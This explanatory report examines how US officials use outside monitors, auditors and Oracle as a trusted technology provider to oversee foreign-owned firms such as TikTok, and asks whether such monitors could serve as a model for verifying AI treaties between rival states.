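# Third-party monitoring of foreign-owned apps and networks for governments, and its use as a model for treaty verification

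## Which agreements put outside monitors inside foreign-owned companies

In third-party monitoring of a foreign-owned company, an outside firm watches how the company handles its data, software, staff and facilities, and reports its findings to the government of the country where the company does business. In the United States, these arrangements are a compromise between officials and the foreign owner. Officials fear that the owner could use an American business to collect information on people, interrupt a supply the government depends on, or pass technology to another state. The owner wants to buy the business or keep running it. Officials could block the deal or allow it without conditions. Under a monitoring arrangement, the deal goes ahead, but the company accepts written conditions and a paid outsider checks that it meets them.

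The conditions are set out in a contract called a security agreement. Officials often call it a mitigation agreement, because they use "mitigation" for any measure that reduces a national security risk without stopping the transaction. Two interagency committees in Washington negotiate the agreements discussed here, one for foreign investment in general and the other for telecommunications.

### CFIUS and the Defense Production Act

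The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews the national security risks of foreign purchases of American businesses, certain smaller foreign investments and some real estate deals. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975. The Treasury Department chairs it, and the other regular members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. Most companies file voluntarily. The committee then has 45 days to review the deal and can take up to 45 more to investigate it. It can clear the deal, clear it with conditions, or refer it to the President, who can prohibit it or order the foreign owner to sell.

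A company that accepts the conditions of a security agreement gains legal certainty in return. According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, a cleared transaction normally receives a "safe harbor," meaning that neither the committee nor the President will review it again. The company loses this protection if it has misled the government on a material point or materially violated its agreement.

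CFIUS's powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress overhauled in 2018. Under that section, CFIUS may not enter into an agreement unless it determines that the agreement resolves the national security concerns. In making that determination, it must take "into consideration" whether the terms are reasonably calculated to be effective, to allow compliance "in an appropriately verifiable way", and to enable effective monitoring and enforcement. The section does not strictly require the terms to meet these three criteria, but CFIUS treats them as preconditions in its public account of its mitigation powers. It also lists another precondition, that no other law deals adequately with the risk.

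Outside monitors can help an agreement meet these tests, because a promise that nobody can check is unlikely to pass them. The committee must therefore also write a compliance plan for every agreement and keep it up to date. The plan has to name the agency with primary responsibility and set out how, and how often, officials will check compliance, what they will do if the company stops cooperating, and whether an independent entity will carry out the reviews. If the company hires such an entity, the committee must make sure that the entity owes the company no fiduciary duty, meaning no legal obligation to put the company's interests first. Congress plainly expected outside monitors to be used but did not make them compulsory.

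The company's obligations vary with the risk. Typical conditions limit who may enter a facility or log in to a system, keep equipment and operations inside the United States, separate the American computer network from the parent's, or restrict communication between the American business and its foreign investor. Some companies must obtain the government's non-objection before moving stored data to a new location.

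For each agreement, the Treasury designates itself and at least one other CFIUS member agency as monitoring agencies to check compliance. They hold a kick-off meeting with the company, read its periodic reports, question its staff and visit its sites. They also rely on people within the company. A security officer oversees day-to-day compliance, and some agreements add a security director, a board observer, or a proxy holder who represents the foreign investor in the company's governance so that the investor stays passive. CFIUS also brings in outside firms "where appropriate" because, it says, they often have technical or industry expertise that the agencies need and can put people on a problem quickly.

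### Team Telecom and the power to license

International phone carriers, satellite operators and the owners of undersea cables need authorizations from the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which gives the government a second point of leverage over foreign owners. Before 2020, the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense already advised the FCC on such applicants under the informal name "Team Telecom" (FCC, 2020). The White House's *Executive Order 13913* (2020), signed by President Trump on April 4, made the group a formal committee chaired by the Attorney General. It also gave the committee 120 days for a first review of an application, and 90 more if the ordinary conditions will not contain the risk.

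Team Telecom advises the FCC to approve a license application, deny it, or approve it on conditions, and can recommend that the commission modify or revoke an existing license. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *FCC Enforces Team Telecom Mitigation Commitments Against Marlink* (2026), Team Telecom frequently negotiates a letter of assurance or a more formal security agreement with the applicant. The FCC then makes the commitments conditions of the license, so a company that breaks its commitments to the Justice Department also violates its license. Marlink, a satellite communications provider, gave such a letter in 2022, promising the department at least 30 days' notice before any foreign employee gained access to specified American communications infrastructure and customer information.

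CFIUS reviews a transaction and, once it has cleared the deal, normally does nothing further except monitor it. Team Telecom oversees licenses that remain in effect, and a majority of its members can decide to review an existing license for new risks. The executive order makes the committee itself responsible for monitoring and does not provide for outside firms, so any requirement for an external auditor has to come from the telecom company's own agreement.

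### Monitor, auditor and technology provider

These agreements involve three kinds of outsider. Official lists tend to group them together, though their day-to-day work is quite different. The draft agreement that TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, proposed to CFIUS in August 2022 describes their jobs most clearly. The parties never signed it, so the descriptions below cover what the three would have done.

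A *third-party monitor* watches compliance continuously. At TikTok's American subsidiary, the monitor's staff would have routinely attended meetings of the board and its security committee, read access logs, talked to managers and engineers, reviewed contracts with new suppliers, and monitored dealings between the subsidiary and ByteDance. If they had found a possible violation, they would have reported it to the monitoring agencies within a day.

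A *third-party auditor* checks compliance at set times and is not present between audits. Under the TikTok draft, the agencies could call for a general compliance audit no more than once a year. The auditor would have followed a plan the agencies had approved and written a report listing the deficiencies. An audit can be thorough, but it is poorly suited to catching conduct that starts after one visit and stops before the next.

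The *trusted technology provider* hosts the monitored system and inspects its code and data flows. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, was to hold this role at TikTok. Its engineers would have run the servers that held American users' data, controlled who could reach that data, and examined the app's source code before compiling it into the version people install. The provider can block an improper login, whereas a monitor can only report one. This makes the provider the most powerful of the three, but it also has the greatest conflict of interest because it sells a service to the company it polices. The draft agreement therefore had the monitor watch Oracle as well as TikTok.

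### How many agreements there are

The number of agreements and conditions that CFIUS monitors rose from 166 in 2020 to 246 in 2023, according to the law firm Freshfields' *After the mitigation boom* (2026), which finds that 2024 was the first year the number fell since CFIUS began reporting it. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2024 gives the total at the end of that year as 242. The latest count, which CFIUS published in August 2026, is 234 at the end of 2025.

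Old agreements are ending faster than new ones are being signed. The committee terminated 25 in 2024 and 23 in 2025, roughly a tenth of the stock each year. At that pace, a typical agreement would last about a decade. Fewer new deals also need one. According to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), another law firm's analysis, CFIUS cleared about 14 percent of notices (the full-length filings, as opposed to short declarations) with a security agreement in 2022 and about 15 percent in 2023. The share fell to about 8 percent in 2024 (16 of 209 notices), which the committee rounds to nine in its own report, and to about 7 percent in 2025 (15 notices).

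One possible cause is a policy change in February 2025, when the Trump administration told agencies to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex and open-ended" agreements and to prefer concrete measures with an end date. But the sharpest drop came in 2024, before that administration took office, and Dechert warns that the figures do not establish a causal link. Freshfields points to newer rules that partly overlap with these agreements, including a Justice Department program that restricts transfers of bulk personal data to countries of concern. CFIUS may impose conditions only where other laws fall short, so each such rule weakens the case for an agreement. Freshfields has an interest here because it advises investors who want to be rid of old obligations.

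DLA Piper (2026), a third law firm, observes that some concerns may be too fundamental, too difficult to monitor or too commercially burdensome for an agreement to resolve. The falling share is therefore not a sign that reviewers have relaxed. The committee's reports give DLA Piper's observation a little support. Parties abandoned seven deals in 2025, up from four in 2024, after CFIUS either could not find adequate conditions or proposed ones they would not accept. These are small numbers, and the reports do not separate the two reasons.

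Official monitoring has been uneven too. The agencies made 29 site visits in 2021 and 79 in 2024, which by Freshfields' calculation raised coverage from 17 percent of agreements to about 32 percent. In 2025 they made only 40, and by the same calculation coverage fell back to roughly 17 percent. CFIUS does not explain the drop, though it does describe staff shortages and lapses in government funding that froze deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total. An outside monitor paid by the company would not have depended on a congressional appropriation, an advantage that the official descriptions leave out.

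CFIUS does not report how many of the 234 agreements and conditions involve an outside monitor or auditor, so the number that do is probably well below 234. Freshfields, whose team includes CFIUS specialists, writes that the committee has generally assumed Chinese parties cannot be relied on to comply, and that most active agreements are therefore with investors from friendly countries. Most of the American experience with security agreements, then, comes from owners the government already more or less trusted. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of distinct Chinese filings fell while the share of deals cleared with conditions rose, because officials had turned to indirect risks, such as an allied investor's own ties to China.

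### The TikTok case in dates

TikTok is the main exception. It is Chinese-owned and has a large American audience, and its parent company, ByteDance, negotiated an unusually detailed monitoring plan with the US government. The case arose from ByteDance's acquisition of the video app Musical.ly in November 2017.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | CFIUS opens an inquiry into the Musical.ly deal |
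| August 14, 2020 | President Trump orders ByteDance to divest TikTok's US assets and user data |
| August 23, 2022 | Date of the last draft security agreement that TikTok proposes to CFIUS |
| April 2024 | A new law requires ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the US market |
| January 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds the law |
| January 2026 | A majority American-owned joint venture takes over TikTok's US operations |

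The 2022 draft became public because the dispute went to court. It shows how a security agreement works, which outsiders can't see from the confidential ones.

### From a security agreement to a treaty

Governments that negotiate limits on advanced AI would face a problem like the one CFIUS faces. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping its commitments, but that evidence would be inside data centers that also hold commercial and military secrets. One proposed solution is a *treaty intermediary*, a body or firm that inspects for the parties to a treaty and tells them whether each is complying, without passing on everything it sees. The *host state* is the country on whose territory, or under whose law, the inspected facility operates.

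The third-party monitor looks like a promising starting point for treaty verification because it is an outsider with deep access to someone else's systems and a duty to report on them. But a CFIUS monitor reports to one government, which is also the host state, and may have to hand over whatever that government asks to see. A treaty intermediary would report to a foreign rival about facilities the host state controls, and would have to keep most of what it learned confidential. Could an intermediary modeled on the American monitors verify an AI treaty between rival states, and what would have to change first?

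## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the monitor

A company under a security agreement usually hires and pays its own monitor. Clients can ordinarily cut a consultant's budget or replace the consultant, and a monitor that knows this may soften its reports. The 2022 draft agreement still required ByteDance and its TikTok companies to pay the monitor, but gave most of a client's other powers to the monitoring agencies. The agencies could reject a proposed firm, demand changes to its contract and block its dismissal.

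### Oracle's terms

Article VIII of the draft dealt with Oracle, the trusted technology provider. It barred ByteDance, the TikTok companies and their affiliates from holding any financial or voting interest in Oracle, and from controlling its work except as needed to enforce their contract with it. Once the agreement took effect, Section 8.1 also barred the companies from making any deal that gave Oracle shares in them or a say in their governance. They had to treat Oracle as an "arm's-length commercial vendor".

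The draft security agreement was to be signed by the government, ByteDance and three TikTok companies, but not by Oracle. Oracle's duties would have come from a second contract, a master services agreement with the companies, which had to include every provision of the security agreement that concerned Oracle. The companies had 45 days to send the agencies a first version, and the agencies then had 45 days to object. Silence counted as approval. The draft's term for this was "non-objection", and the same rule applied to most appointments and policies. The agencies could also order changes to the contract later if compliance required them.

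The two-contract structure awkwardly made TikTok's side responsible for ensuring that its own inspector did its job. Under section 8.3 of the draft, a requirement that the companies "ensure" Oracle did something meant that they had to enforce the services contract against Oracle. The agencies did have direct access to Oracle, and on a day's notice could visit its facilities, meet its staff and inspect its records.

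TikTok's side could not fire Oracle without the agencies' written consent, so silence did not count as approval. It could request consent only on the ground that Oracle had broken material terms of the contract, and it had to supply evidence. The agencies could order Oracle's replacement whenever they chose, and the companies would then have had 30 days to propose another vendor.

The companies had to pay Oracle enough to do all its work, at "industry-standard rates for comparable services" that they negotiated with Oracle. They also had to send the monitor and the agencies a budget report twice a year. Oracle alone judged whether it had enough funds, and it had to tell the agencies promptly if it believed it did not.

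Code inspection had a faster timetable. ByteDance had 15 days to fix a shortage of money or time, and Oracle had to report the problem to the monitor and the agencies if it lasted more than five days. The security committee of the American subsidiary could dispute Oracle's price, but only by a unanimous decision, and the deadlines paused until the dispute was settled. ByteDance's commercial interest in releasing updates was probably the best protection. No new version of the app could reach American users until Oracle had finished inspecting it, so underfunding Oracle would have delayed ByteDance's own releases.

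These clauses protected Oracle from being underpaid, but they did much less to limit the influence of a customer that pays well. Section 8.1 set no limit on how much other business ByteDance could place with Oracle, in the United States or abroad, as long as the dealings stayed at arm's length. A supplier that hopes for more work has some reason to keep a customer happy, even if the customer cannot fire it. If Oracle disagreed with the subsidiary about the security of the code, the subsidiary's security committee would decide, but Oracle could appeal to the agencies, whose view prevailed.

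### The other watchers in the draft

The third-party monitor had stricter terms than Oracle. The companies had 30 days from the start of the agreement to nominate a firm, and the agencies had 30 days to object. After one objection, the companies named another candidate. After a second, they had to submit three names, from which the agencies could choose. The agencies could therefore reject any number of firms but could not propose one themselves. A full round of objections could have taken more than three months.

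Treating silence as approval is a weakness when officials are short of time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined five CFIUS member agencies. Its *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) reports that officials outside the Treasury said staffing levels affected their monitoring. The draft paused the 30-day period during a government shutdown but not during an ordinary staff shortage. The agencies could still give themselves more time, because the period began only when they decided they had all the information they needed about a nominee.

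The monitor had to be an American firm using only US citizens living in the United States, unless the agencies agreed otherwise. It could have no current or past contractual, financial or fiduciary relationship with ByteDance, the TikTok companies or their affiliates. That rule did not mention Oracle, although the monitor's job included monitoring Oracle. A firm that had consulted for Oracle for years would have met the rule, and only an objection from the agencies could have blocked its appointment.

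TikTok US Data Security, the ByteDance-owned subsidiary created in 2022 to run TikTok's sensitive American functions, hired the monitor. Their contract had to make the agencies third-party beneficiaries, which generally allows someone who has not signed a contract to enforce it. Section 8.2 set no such requirement for Oracle's contract. The monitor would have owed a fiduciary duty to the agencies and reported directly to them, with no obligation to the companies that could limit what it passed on. TikTok US Data Security had to pay all the monitor's fees, including the cost of any simulated attacks the monitor ordered, and none of the companies could withhold payment or otherwise retaliate. The companies needed the agencies' written consent to remove the monitor. The agencies could, at any time and for any reason, have it dismissed within three days.

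The monitor would also have sent the agencies a confidential annual report on its work, the resources it had used and any restrictions it had met. Neither the companies nor Oracle would have been allowed to request a copy. The monitor could therefore have reported a loss of access without the companies reading the complaint, and the agencies could have used the report to judge the monitor's performance.

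These arrangements make the monitor loyal to the government, but not necessarily impartial. The agencies can dismiss the firm at will, so it has as much reason to please them as an ordinary consultant has to please a client. CFIUS wants that loyalty, but a monitor that two rival governments had to trust would need different terms.

The plan called for three more outside firms. One, the *source code inspector*, would have tested the code for vulnerabilities in the same secure facility where Oracle examined it. The inspector had the best payment terms in the draft, because the companies would have had to place its fee in escrow, an account held by a neutral party, each year before it had found anything. But TikTok US Data Security and Oracle would have selected the inspector together, so Oracle would have helped choose the firm that rechecked code Oracle had already reviewed.

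A *cybersecurity auditor* would have examined Oracle's own work, including its tools for reviewing code and its setup of the American platform. Oracle would have helped write the audit plan, again subject to the agencies' objection. The subsidiary's security and technology officers could comment on the preliminary findings, but the agencies also had to receive those findings within three days of their completion, so officials could see what changed after the comments. The *third-party auditor*, which would have checked general compliance at the agencies' request, had to be independent and based in the United States, but its article did not expressly bar past work for ByteDance.

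| Outside firm | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who receives its reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted technology provider | The draft names Oracle; the companies propose any successor and the agencies may object | ByteDance and the TikTok companies | The agencies; the companies only for breach and with written consent | The agencies and the monitor |
| Third-party monitor | The companies nominate; the agencies may object, and after two objections may pick from three names | TikTok US Data Security | The agencies at any time; the companies only with written consent | The agencies |
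| Source code inspector | TikTok US Data Security and Oracle; the agencies may object | The companies, through escrow | No rule in its section | The agencies and the monitor, with copies to the companies and Oracle |
| Cybersecurity auditor | TikTok US Data Security; the agencies may object, and after two objections may pick from three names | TikTok US Data Security | No rule in its article | The agencies |
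| Third-party auditor | The company under audit; the agencies may object | The company under audit | No rule in its article | The agencies, the monitor, and the subsidiary's security committee and security officer |

The companies also had to employ a compliance officer at TikTok Inc. and a security officer at TikTok US Data Security. The agencies could veto either officer's appointment or removal, and the companies could not cut the officers' pay for trying to enforce the agreement. Both officers had one day to report an actual or potential violation to the monitor and the agencies, and the monitor had the same deadline. Concealing a breach would therefore have required several people in different organizations, with different careers to protect, to keep quiet, although the companies being monitored paid all of them.

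### How CFIUS monitors get their work

Most security agreements are confidential, so the TikTok draft cannot be compared with many others. The U.S. Code requires much less than the draft did. Its only rule on a monitor's conflicts of interest bans a fiduciary duty to the company. It does not cover fees, past or future business with the company, or shares in it, so a monitor could comply and still depend on the company for most of its income. The draft added a positive duty to the agencies and barred firms that had an earlier client relationship with the company. Those protections came from the contract, so CFIUS would have to negotiate them again in the next case.

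Congress had a reason to welcome outside firms, since the same section requires CFIUS to check compliance without "unnecessarily diverting" its resources from new cases. GAO found that the number of agreements had grown roughly fourfold in a decade. Monitors paid by the companies let the agencies oversee more agreements, but officials still have to vet nominees and read what the monitors send.

CFIUS publishes fairly specific expectations for a company's internal compliance staff. They should act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest of the United States, meet the agencies without other company representatives present, and report conflicts between this duty and their other positions. The same guidance has no comparable list for outside monitors. CFIUS does praise them in it for "devising improvements" as well as finding gaps, so it evidently wants monitors to help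 companies comply as well as detect their failures.

Monitoring firms have written the most detailed public descriptions of the job, and they have an obvious interest in it. The fullest is *Third Party Monitors in CFIUS National Security Mitigation Agreements* (2021), by Cook, Levesque and Shahid, who were all senior managing directors at Ankura, a consulting firm that sells monitoring. They say the monitor works inside the company as a fiduciary of the agencies, which suggests that the fiduciary clause in the TikTok draft followed normal practice. They also call the monitor an "honest broker" between the two sides and a coach to the company's managers, and say that in suitable cases the monitor can argue for the company's preferred outcome with the agencies.

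A company with a young compliance program may well need advice, which can prevent breaches that a stricter monitor would only record. But a monitor that has to judge its own advice is in the same position as an accountant auditing books she helped prepare. Cook, Levesque and Shahid recommend that a monitor keep a library of template security policies, help the company choose its controls and then test whether those controls work. Under their approach, the monitor also coordinates with the company's security officer on which controls it will review in each period, which is efficient but gives the company advance notice. The TikTok draft reduced this second weakness by letting the monitor demand any information it thought necessary and launch test attacks at its own discretion.

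An earlier Ankura memorandum, Cook, Banerji and Klemencic's *Successful CFIUS Monitorships* (2018), says the monitor should win the trust of both the government and the company. The government must believe that the monitor is as energetic as officials would be doing the work themselves, and the company must believe that the monitor will avoid "unnecessary friction". These aims conflict when the monitor finds a serious problem, because the government wants a report within a day and the company would prefer time to fix the problem first.

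Firms in this market also sell related services. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) lists CFIUS due diligence, compliance-program design, third-party audits and third-party monitorships among its offerings. This is not improper, and a ban on past relationships, like the one in the TikTok draft, would stop a firm from monitoring its own advisory client. But a firm would still gain from a reputation for being easy to work with, because investors and their lawyers buy the advice and companies like theirs nominate the monitors. It also needs the agencies' goodwill, because they can veto it in every later case. CFIUS does not say how often it rejects a nominee, so outsiders cannot tell which pressure is stronger.

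To tighten selection, Cook, Levesque and Shahid recommend that each security agreement specify the monitor's duties and required qualifications. They cite an October 2018 Justice Department memorandum on monitors in criminal cases as a useful benchmark. The recommendation partly serves their firm's own interest, since the firm wants monitoring work and detailed qualifications favor experienced firms. It also suggests that in 2021 many agreements still included little detail about who was fit to be a monitor.

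### Oracle as supplier and shareholder

Oracle's independence as TikTok's monitor is more open to question than any consulting firm's. When the Trump administration approved the plan for the TikTok joint venture, the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that Oracle would handle the venture's security and "independently monitor" all its US operations. Oracle was already selling services to TikTok, and in January 2026 it also became a part-owner.

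Oracle confirms in *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), part of its annual filing for the year to May 31, 2026, that it owns 15 percent of TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. It accounts for the stake by the equity method, which companies use when they have significant influence over a business without controlling it. Oracle records its share of the joint venture's profits or losses in its own results, so its earnings improve when TikTok does well in America. The two companies are also related parties under accounting rules. On May 31, 2026, Oracle held $2.3 billion in investments that do not trade on a market, and the joint venture made up the "substantial majority" of them.

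Oracle is still a technology vendor to TikTok while holding a stake in the joint venture. Clayton Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors on an earnings call that Oracle also had a seat on the venture's board. In remarks that appear in CEOInterviews' *Clayton Magouyrk on TikTok investment*, he said the deal had not affected Oracle's revenue as a vendor and that this business was "continuing as it was". He did not give an amount, and Oracle's annual filing provides only an upper limit, since no single customer accounted for 10 percent or more of revenue in any of the last three fiscal years.

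Section 8.1 of the 2022 draft would have forbidden both the shares and the board seat, but the draft never took effect. Had it been in force, Oracle's investment would have required an amendment or a waiver, and the agencies were to consider waivers with "a presumption of denial". Oracle's basic role of guarding TikTok's data had stayed much the same, yet in 2026 the government accepted its owning 15 percent of TikTok, after the parties had proposed in 2022 that it own none.

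Owning shares gives Oracle a stronger reason than before to prevent a serious breach, which would damage the joint venture's value. It also gives Oracle a reason to deal quietly with any breach that does happen, because public exposure or a government penalty would cost it money. Oracle already had some of that second incentive as a supplier, since it would lose revenue if TikTok lost the American market, and the shares add to it. The board seat also raises a legal question. A director ordinarily owes loyalty to the company, and Congress told CFIUS to keep loyalty to the company out of a monitor's obligations. That rule covers CFIUS agreements, however, and may not reach a joint venture approved under the 2024 divestiture law.

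There is a good case for using Oracle anyway. Its engineers run the servers and can see activity that a visiting monitor would have to ask about. It can assign more specialists to a difficult code review than a small firm could. TikTok accounts for less than a tenth of its revenue, so losing the contract would hurt Oracle but not ruin it, whereas a small monitor might depend largely on a single contract. Oracle is also likely to stay, because the joint venture would find it difficult to drop a firm that hosts its systems, owns 15 percent of its equity and sits on its board. A monitor that expects to be there in ten years can learn a system properly.

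Most of these advantages come from Oracle's size and its role as host, and the 2022 draft would have secured them without giving it shares. Oracle would have had access through the services contract, and TikTok's side could not have dismissed it without the agencies' consent. The investment mainly adds a board seat and a longer commitment, but it also means that Oracle profits when the company it monitors does. That may be tolerable if someone without the same interest checks Oracle's work, as the third-party monitor would have done under the draft.

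The public knows far less about the terms that bind Oracle now. Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the deal, wrote to Oracle's chief executives on May 29, 2026, to ask for the agreement that sets out the company's obligations. Markey (2026) notes that Oracle will "assist" the joint venture in reviewing source code, a weaker word than the one in the 2022 draft. He says Oracle refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. He also asks whether Oracle will check that the joint venture has completed the review at all. Without the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether Oracle must report problems to the government, or whether the joint venture could dismiss it for doing so.

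## How the monitor inspects source code

Programmers write software as source code, text that other engineers can read. A program called a compiler must translate it into executable code, a long string of ones and zeros that people cannot read, before a phone or server can run it. A hidden function is therefore much easier for an inspector to find in the source code. But phones run the executable code, so the inspector also needs to know that the app in the store was compiled from the source code they read.

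Under the 2022 draft agreement, ByteDance's engineers in China would have kept writing TikTok's code, and Oracle would have had to solve both problems as set out in Article IX.

### The path of one update

If ByteDance had wanted to add a button for saving videos to a private list, it would have needed new code both in the app and on TikTok's servers. The app code would draw the button and respond to taps, and the server code would store the list and send it back the next time the user logged in.

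ByteDance would first have put both parts into the Dedicated Transparency Center, a secure computing environment for examining the code. It was separate from the servers that ran TikTok. The main center had to be in the United States, supporting centers could be in Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, and at least one center had to be inside Oracle's facilities. ByteDance had to keep a complete copy of its code in the Dedicated Transparency Center and update it continuously, so that Oracle could see every change as it happened.

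The center also protected ByteDance's trade secrets. Source code could not leave it, and ByteDance could require Oracle's staff to read the code only there. ByteDance could also monitor activity inside the center to protect its intellectual property, as long as it did not compromise Oracle's confidential inspection. That limit would have been hard to apply, because a company that can see which files an inspector opens learns something about what the inspector suspects.

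With each version of the code, ByteDance had to supply a *software bill of materials*, a list of every component in the software and where it came from. Modern apps contain a lot of code written by others, such as open-source libraries and modules licensed from other companies. Oracle would have used the list to check that each component was the version ByteDance claimed and to look for components with known security flaws. Some licensed components come only as executable code. Oracle had to verify those only as far as it thought necessary and feasible, so parts of the app could have reached users without anyone outside the supplier reading their source code.

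Oracle's engineers would then have examined the update, with automated tools and by hand, for malicious code, ordinary vulnerabilities and "zero days" (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about). Oracle could use any tools it wanted, and it alone decided when an inspection was complete.

Oracle would have had to inspect the update's app code before it reached users. The server code could have gone live first, and Oracle would then have had up to 30 days to inspect it. Companies change server software constantly, often to fix something that has just broken, so holding back every change for inspection would have made TikTok hard to run. However, harmful server code could have run for a month before an inspector looked at it.

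Only Oracle and TikTok US Data Security, the American subsidiary, could compile the code. Oracle would have built the app and the subsidiary would have built the server software, using components stored in Oracle's cloud. They would have produced a new bill of materials, and Oracle would have signed it digitally so that anyone could check who had signed it and whether it had changed since. Server software could not go live without a signed bill of materials. For server code, the signature showed only where the software had come from, because Oracle could sign the bill of materials weeks before it finished inspecting the code.

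TikTok implemented part of this system under Project Texas without a signed agreement. In June 2024 a TikTok executive told the federal appeals court in Washington that Oracle had full access to the source code at centers in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia. Oracle and the subsidiary were both reviewing updates to the app. For the server software, the executive said that the subsidiary reviewed changes and that Oracle could see the code, which is a weaker claim than saying Oracle inspected it.

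### What happens when Oracle finds a problem

If Oracle confirmed a serious new vulnerability, it had one business day to tell the monitoring agencies, the third-party monitor and ByteDance. ByteDance needed to know quickly because only its engineers could fix the flaw.

When Oracle suspected that code was malicious, it instead had to send its report to the agencies and the monitor before telling ByteDance. ByteDance would get a copy afterward if the agencies directed it, and Oracle or the agencies could redact parts of it. A programmer who made an honest mistake can help fix it, but one who wrote malicious code deliberately could use a warning to prepare an explanation. Oracle needed only to believe that the code was malicious and did not have to prove anyone's intent before reporting it to the government.

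ByteDance kept the exclusive right to change the source code. Oracle, the subsidiary, the monitor or the agencies could ask for a change that the agreement required, and ByteDance had three days to answer with a plan. If it refused or did nothing, Oracle had to look for another way to keep TikTok in compliance. If there was none, Oracle would announce that it would suspend some or all American access to TikTok in two to four days.

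Few outside inspectors have such a power, but Oracle did not hold it alone. The agencies could waive the requirement, and a majority of the subsidiary's security committee could stop the suspension by certifying, with detailed reasons, that it was unnecessary. The agencies could then ask Oracle for a confidential report on the committee's decision.

### The first inspection and the second inspector

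Inspecting one update is manageable if the inspector already knows the rest of the code, so Oracle would have had to begin by inspecting all the existing code that TikTok still used. The draft gave it 180 days, which the agencies could extend, starting from the deadline for ByteDance to deliver all its existing code and for the subsidiary to be running TikTok on Oracle's servers. The draft required Oracle to report its progress every month, certify completion within three days of finishing, and send a timetable for repairs a week later.

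ByteDance could keep updating TikTok during those months unless Oracle decided that an update would delay the inspection. Oracle had to examine every update that went ahead before it could call the first inspection complete.

The source code inspector, the outside firm that was to recheck the code, had to follow rules the agencies had approved and report every quarter, even if it found nothing. The companies had 60 days after the same starting date to propose a firm, and the agencies then had 14 days to object, so the inspector might have started more than two months into Oracle's first inspection. It could have caught flaws that Oracle had missed, but it would have had less time to review the same enormous body of code.

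### Two billion lines

In sworn declarations to the appeals court, later reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix*, the government and TikTok disputed whether 180 days was enough to review the code. David Newman, a senior official in the Justice Department's National Security Division, said for the government in July 2024 that ByteDance had told officials in 2022 that TikTok's source code ran to 2 billion lines. By his figures, that is about 40 times the size of Windows and 200 times the size of the video-calling app Zoom. Oracle had estimated that it would need three years to review the code, even if ByteDance stopped changing it. ByteDance changed it regularly, and Newman concluded that a perfect review was impossible.

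The draft gave Oracle 180 days to inspect two billion lines, or about 11.1 million lines a day. Oracle had estimated three years, or about 1.8 million lines a day, so the draft required it to work about six times faster. People could not have read the code line by line in that time. Even if each engineer read 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day, which is generous for careful work, the job would have taken about 3,500 engineers working every day for six months.

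Christopher Simkins, an expert hired by TikTok's lawyers, responded to Newman. He had represented the Justice Department on CFIUS and founded a cybersecurity company. He called Newman's size comparison "apples to oranges" because the 2 billion lines covered TikTok's servers as well as its app, while the Windows and Zoom figures were for applications. In 2022 TikTok's iPhone app had 18.6 million lines, less than 1 percent of the total. Simkins also cited press reports that Google's code had reached 2 billion lines nearly ten years earlier.

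| Code | Lines | Time at the pace of Oracle's estimate | Time at the pace the draft required |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's app and servers | 2 billion | 3 years | 180 days |
| TikTok's iPhone app | 18.6 million | About 10 days | Less than 2 days |

The smaller figure helps TikTok's case only for the app. Even at the slower pace, Oracle could have inspected the whole iPhone app in about ten days, and a typical update would change only a small part of it, so the rule that app updates had to wait for inspection was workable. Most of the code, however, was for the servers. They also handled the government's two main worries, users' data and the recommendation engine, which is the software that chooses which videos each person sees. The server code was the hardest to inspect, yet it could go live before Oracle had looked at it.

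The comparison with Google is weaker. Google shows that a company can manage 2 billion lines of its own code, which its engineers have written and checked in small pieces over many years. Oracle would have had to learn another company's code all at once, without trusting the company that wrote it.

Simkins mainly argued that nobody reviews code by reading every line. Engineers run automated scans over all of it. For open-source components, they examine only the differences from the public originals. They read selected parts by hand and run the finished software in a closed environment to see how it behaves. They use the bill of materials as a map of the code, and after the first inspection they need to study only what has changed. Simkins said he had set up reviews for systems at least as large as TikTok, including telecom networks, and that the code's structure matters more than its length.

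This is a fair description of how the industry works, and it answers the claim that the code's size made the task hopeless. But Simkins did not say how much of TikTok's code was open source, which is where his method saves the most time. He also quoted Oracle's three-year estimate without explaining why Oracle, which knew the same methods, had arrived at a figure six times longer than the deadline. Newman did not publicly say what tools or how many engineers Oracle had assumed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estimate was for a complete reading or for the kind of review that Simkins described.

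The two men also used different standards. Newman asked whether Oracle could achieve a perfect review, while Simkins asked whether the whole set of controls, including code review, would make abuse difficult enough. Article IX set a standard between the two. It required Oracle's engineers to examine "all aspects" of the code, but it let Oracle choose the methods and did not require a person to read each line.

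The choice of standard depends on whom the inspector is trying to catch. Automated scanners are good at finding common programming mistakes but less reliable against a skilled author who knows the code will be checked. Simkins assumed for his analysis that the threat from ByteDance was high. On that assumption, Oracle could probably have made deliberate tampering much riskier for ByteDance but could not have promised the government that the code was clean.

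The government also raised a legal obstacle. Casey Blackburn, an assistant director of national intelligence, said that Chinese law prohibits the export of TikTok's source code without official permission, which he thought Beijing was unlikely to give. Simkins replied that withholding the code would be a material breach by ByteDance, and that the government could then have TikTok suspended. The United States would have had a remedy for the breach but still could not have inspected the code. Blackburn's point is hard to reconcile with TikTok's statement a month earlier that Oracle already had full access to the code in several countries. Perhaps Chinese officials saw a difference between letting a foreign firm read the code in a controlled center and handing it over, but neither declaration settles the matter.

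### What the code does not reveal

Newman also argued that even if Oracle checked every line of code, China could influence Americans through features that TikTok had built for ordinary business reasons. His example was "heating", which lets employees boost a chosen video so that more people see it. TikTok heats videos to promote popular events and attract advertisers, but an employee could use the same feature to promote a video that suited the Chinese government. The code would be identical in both cases, and viewers could not tell that anyone had boosted the video.

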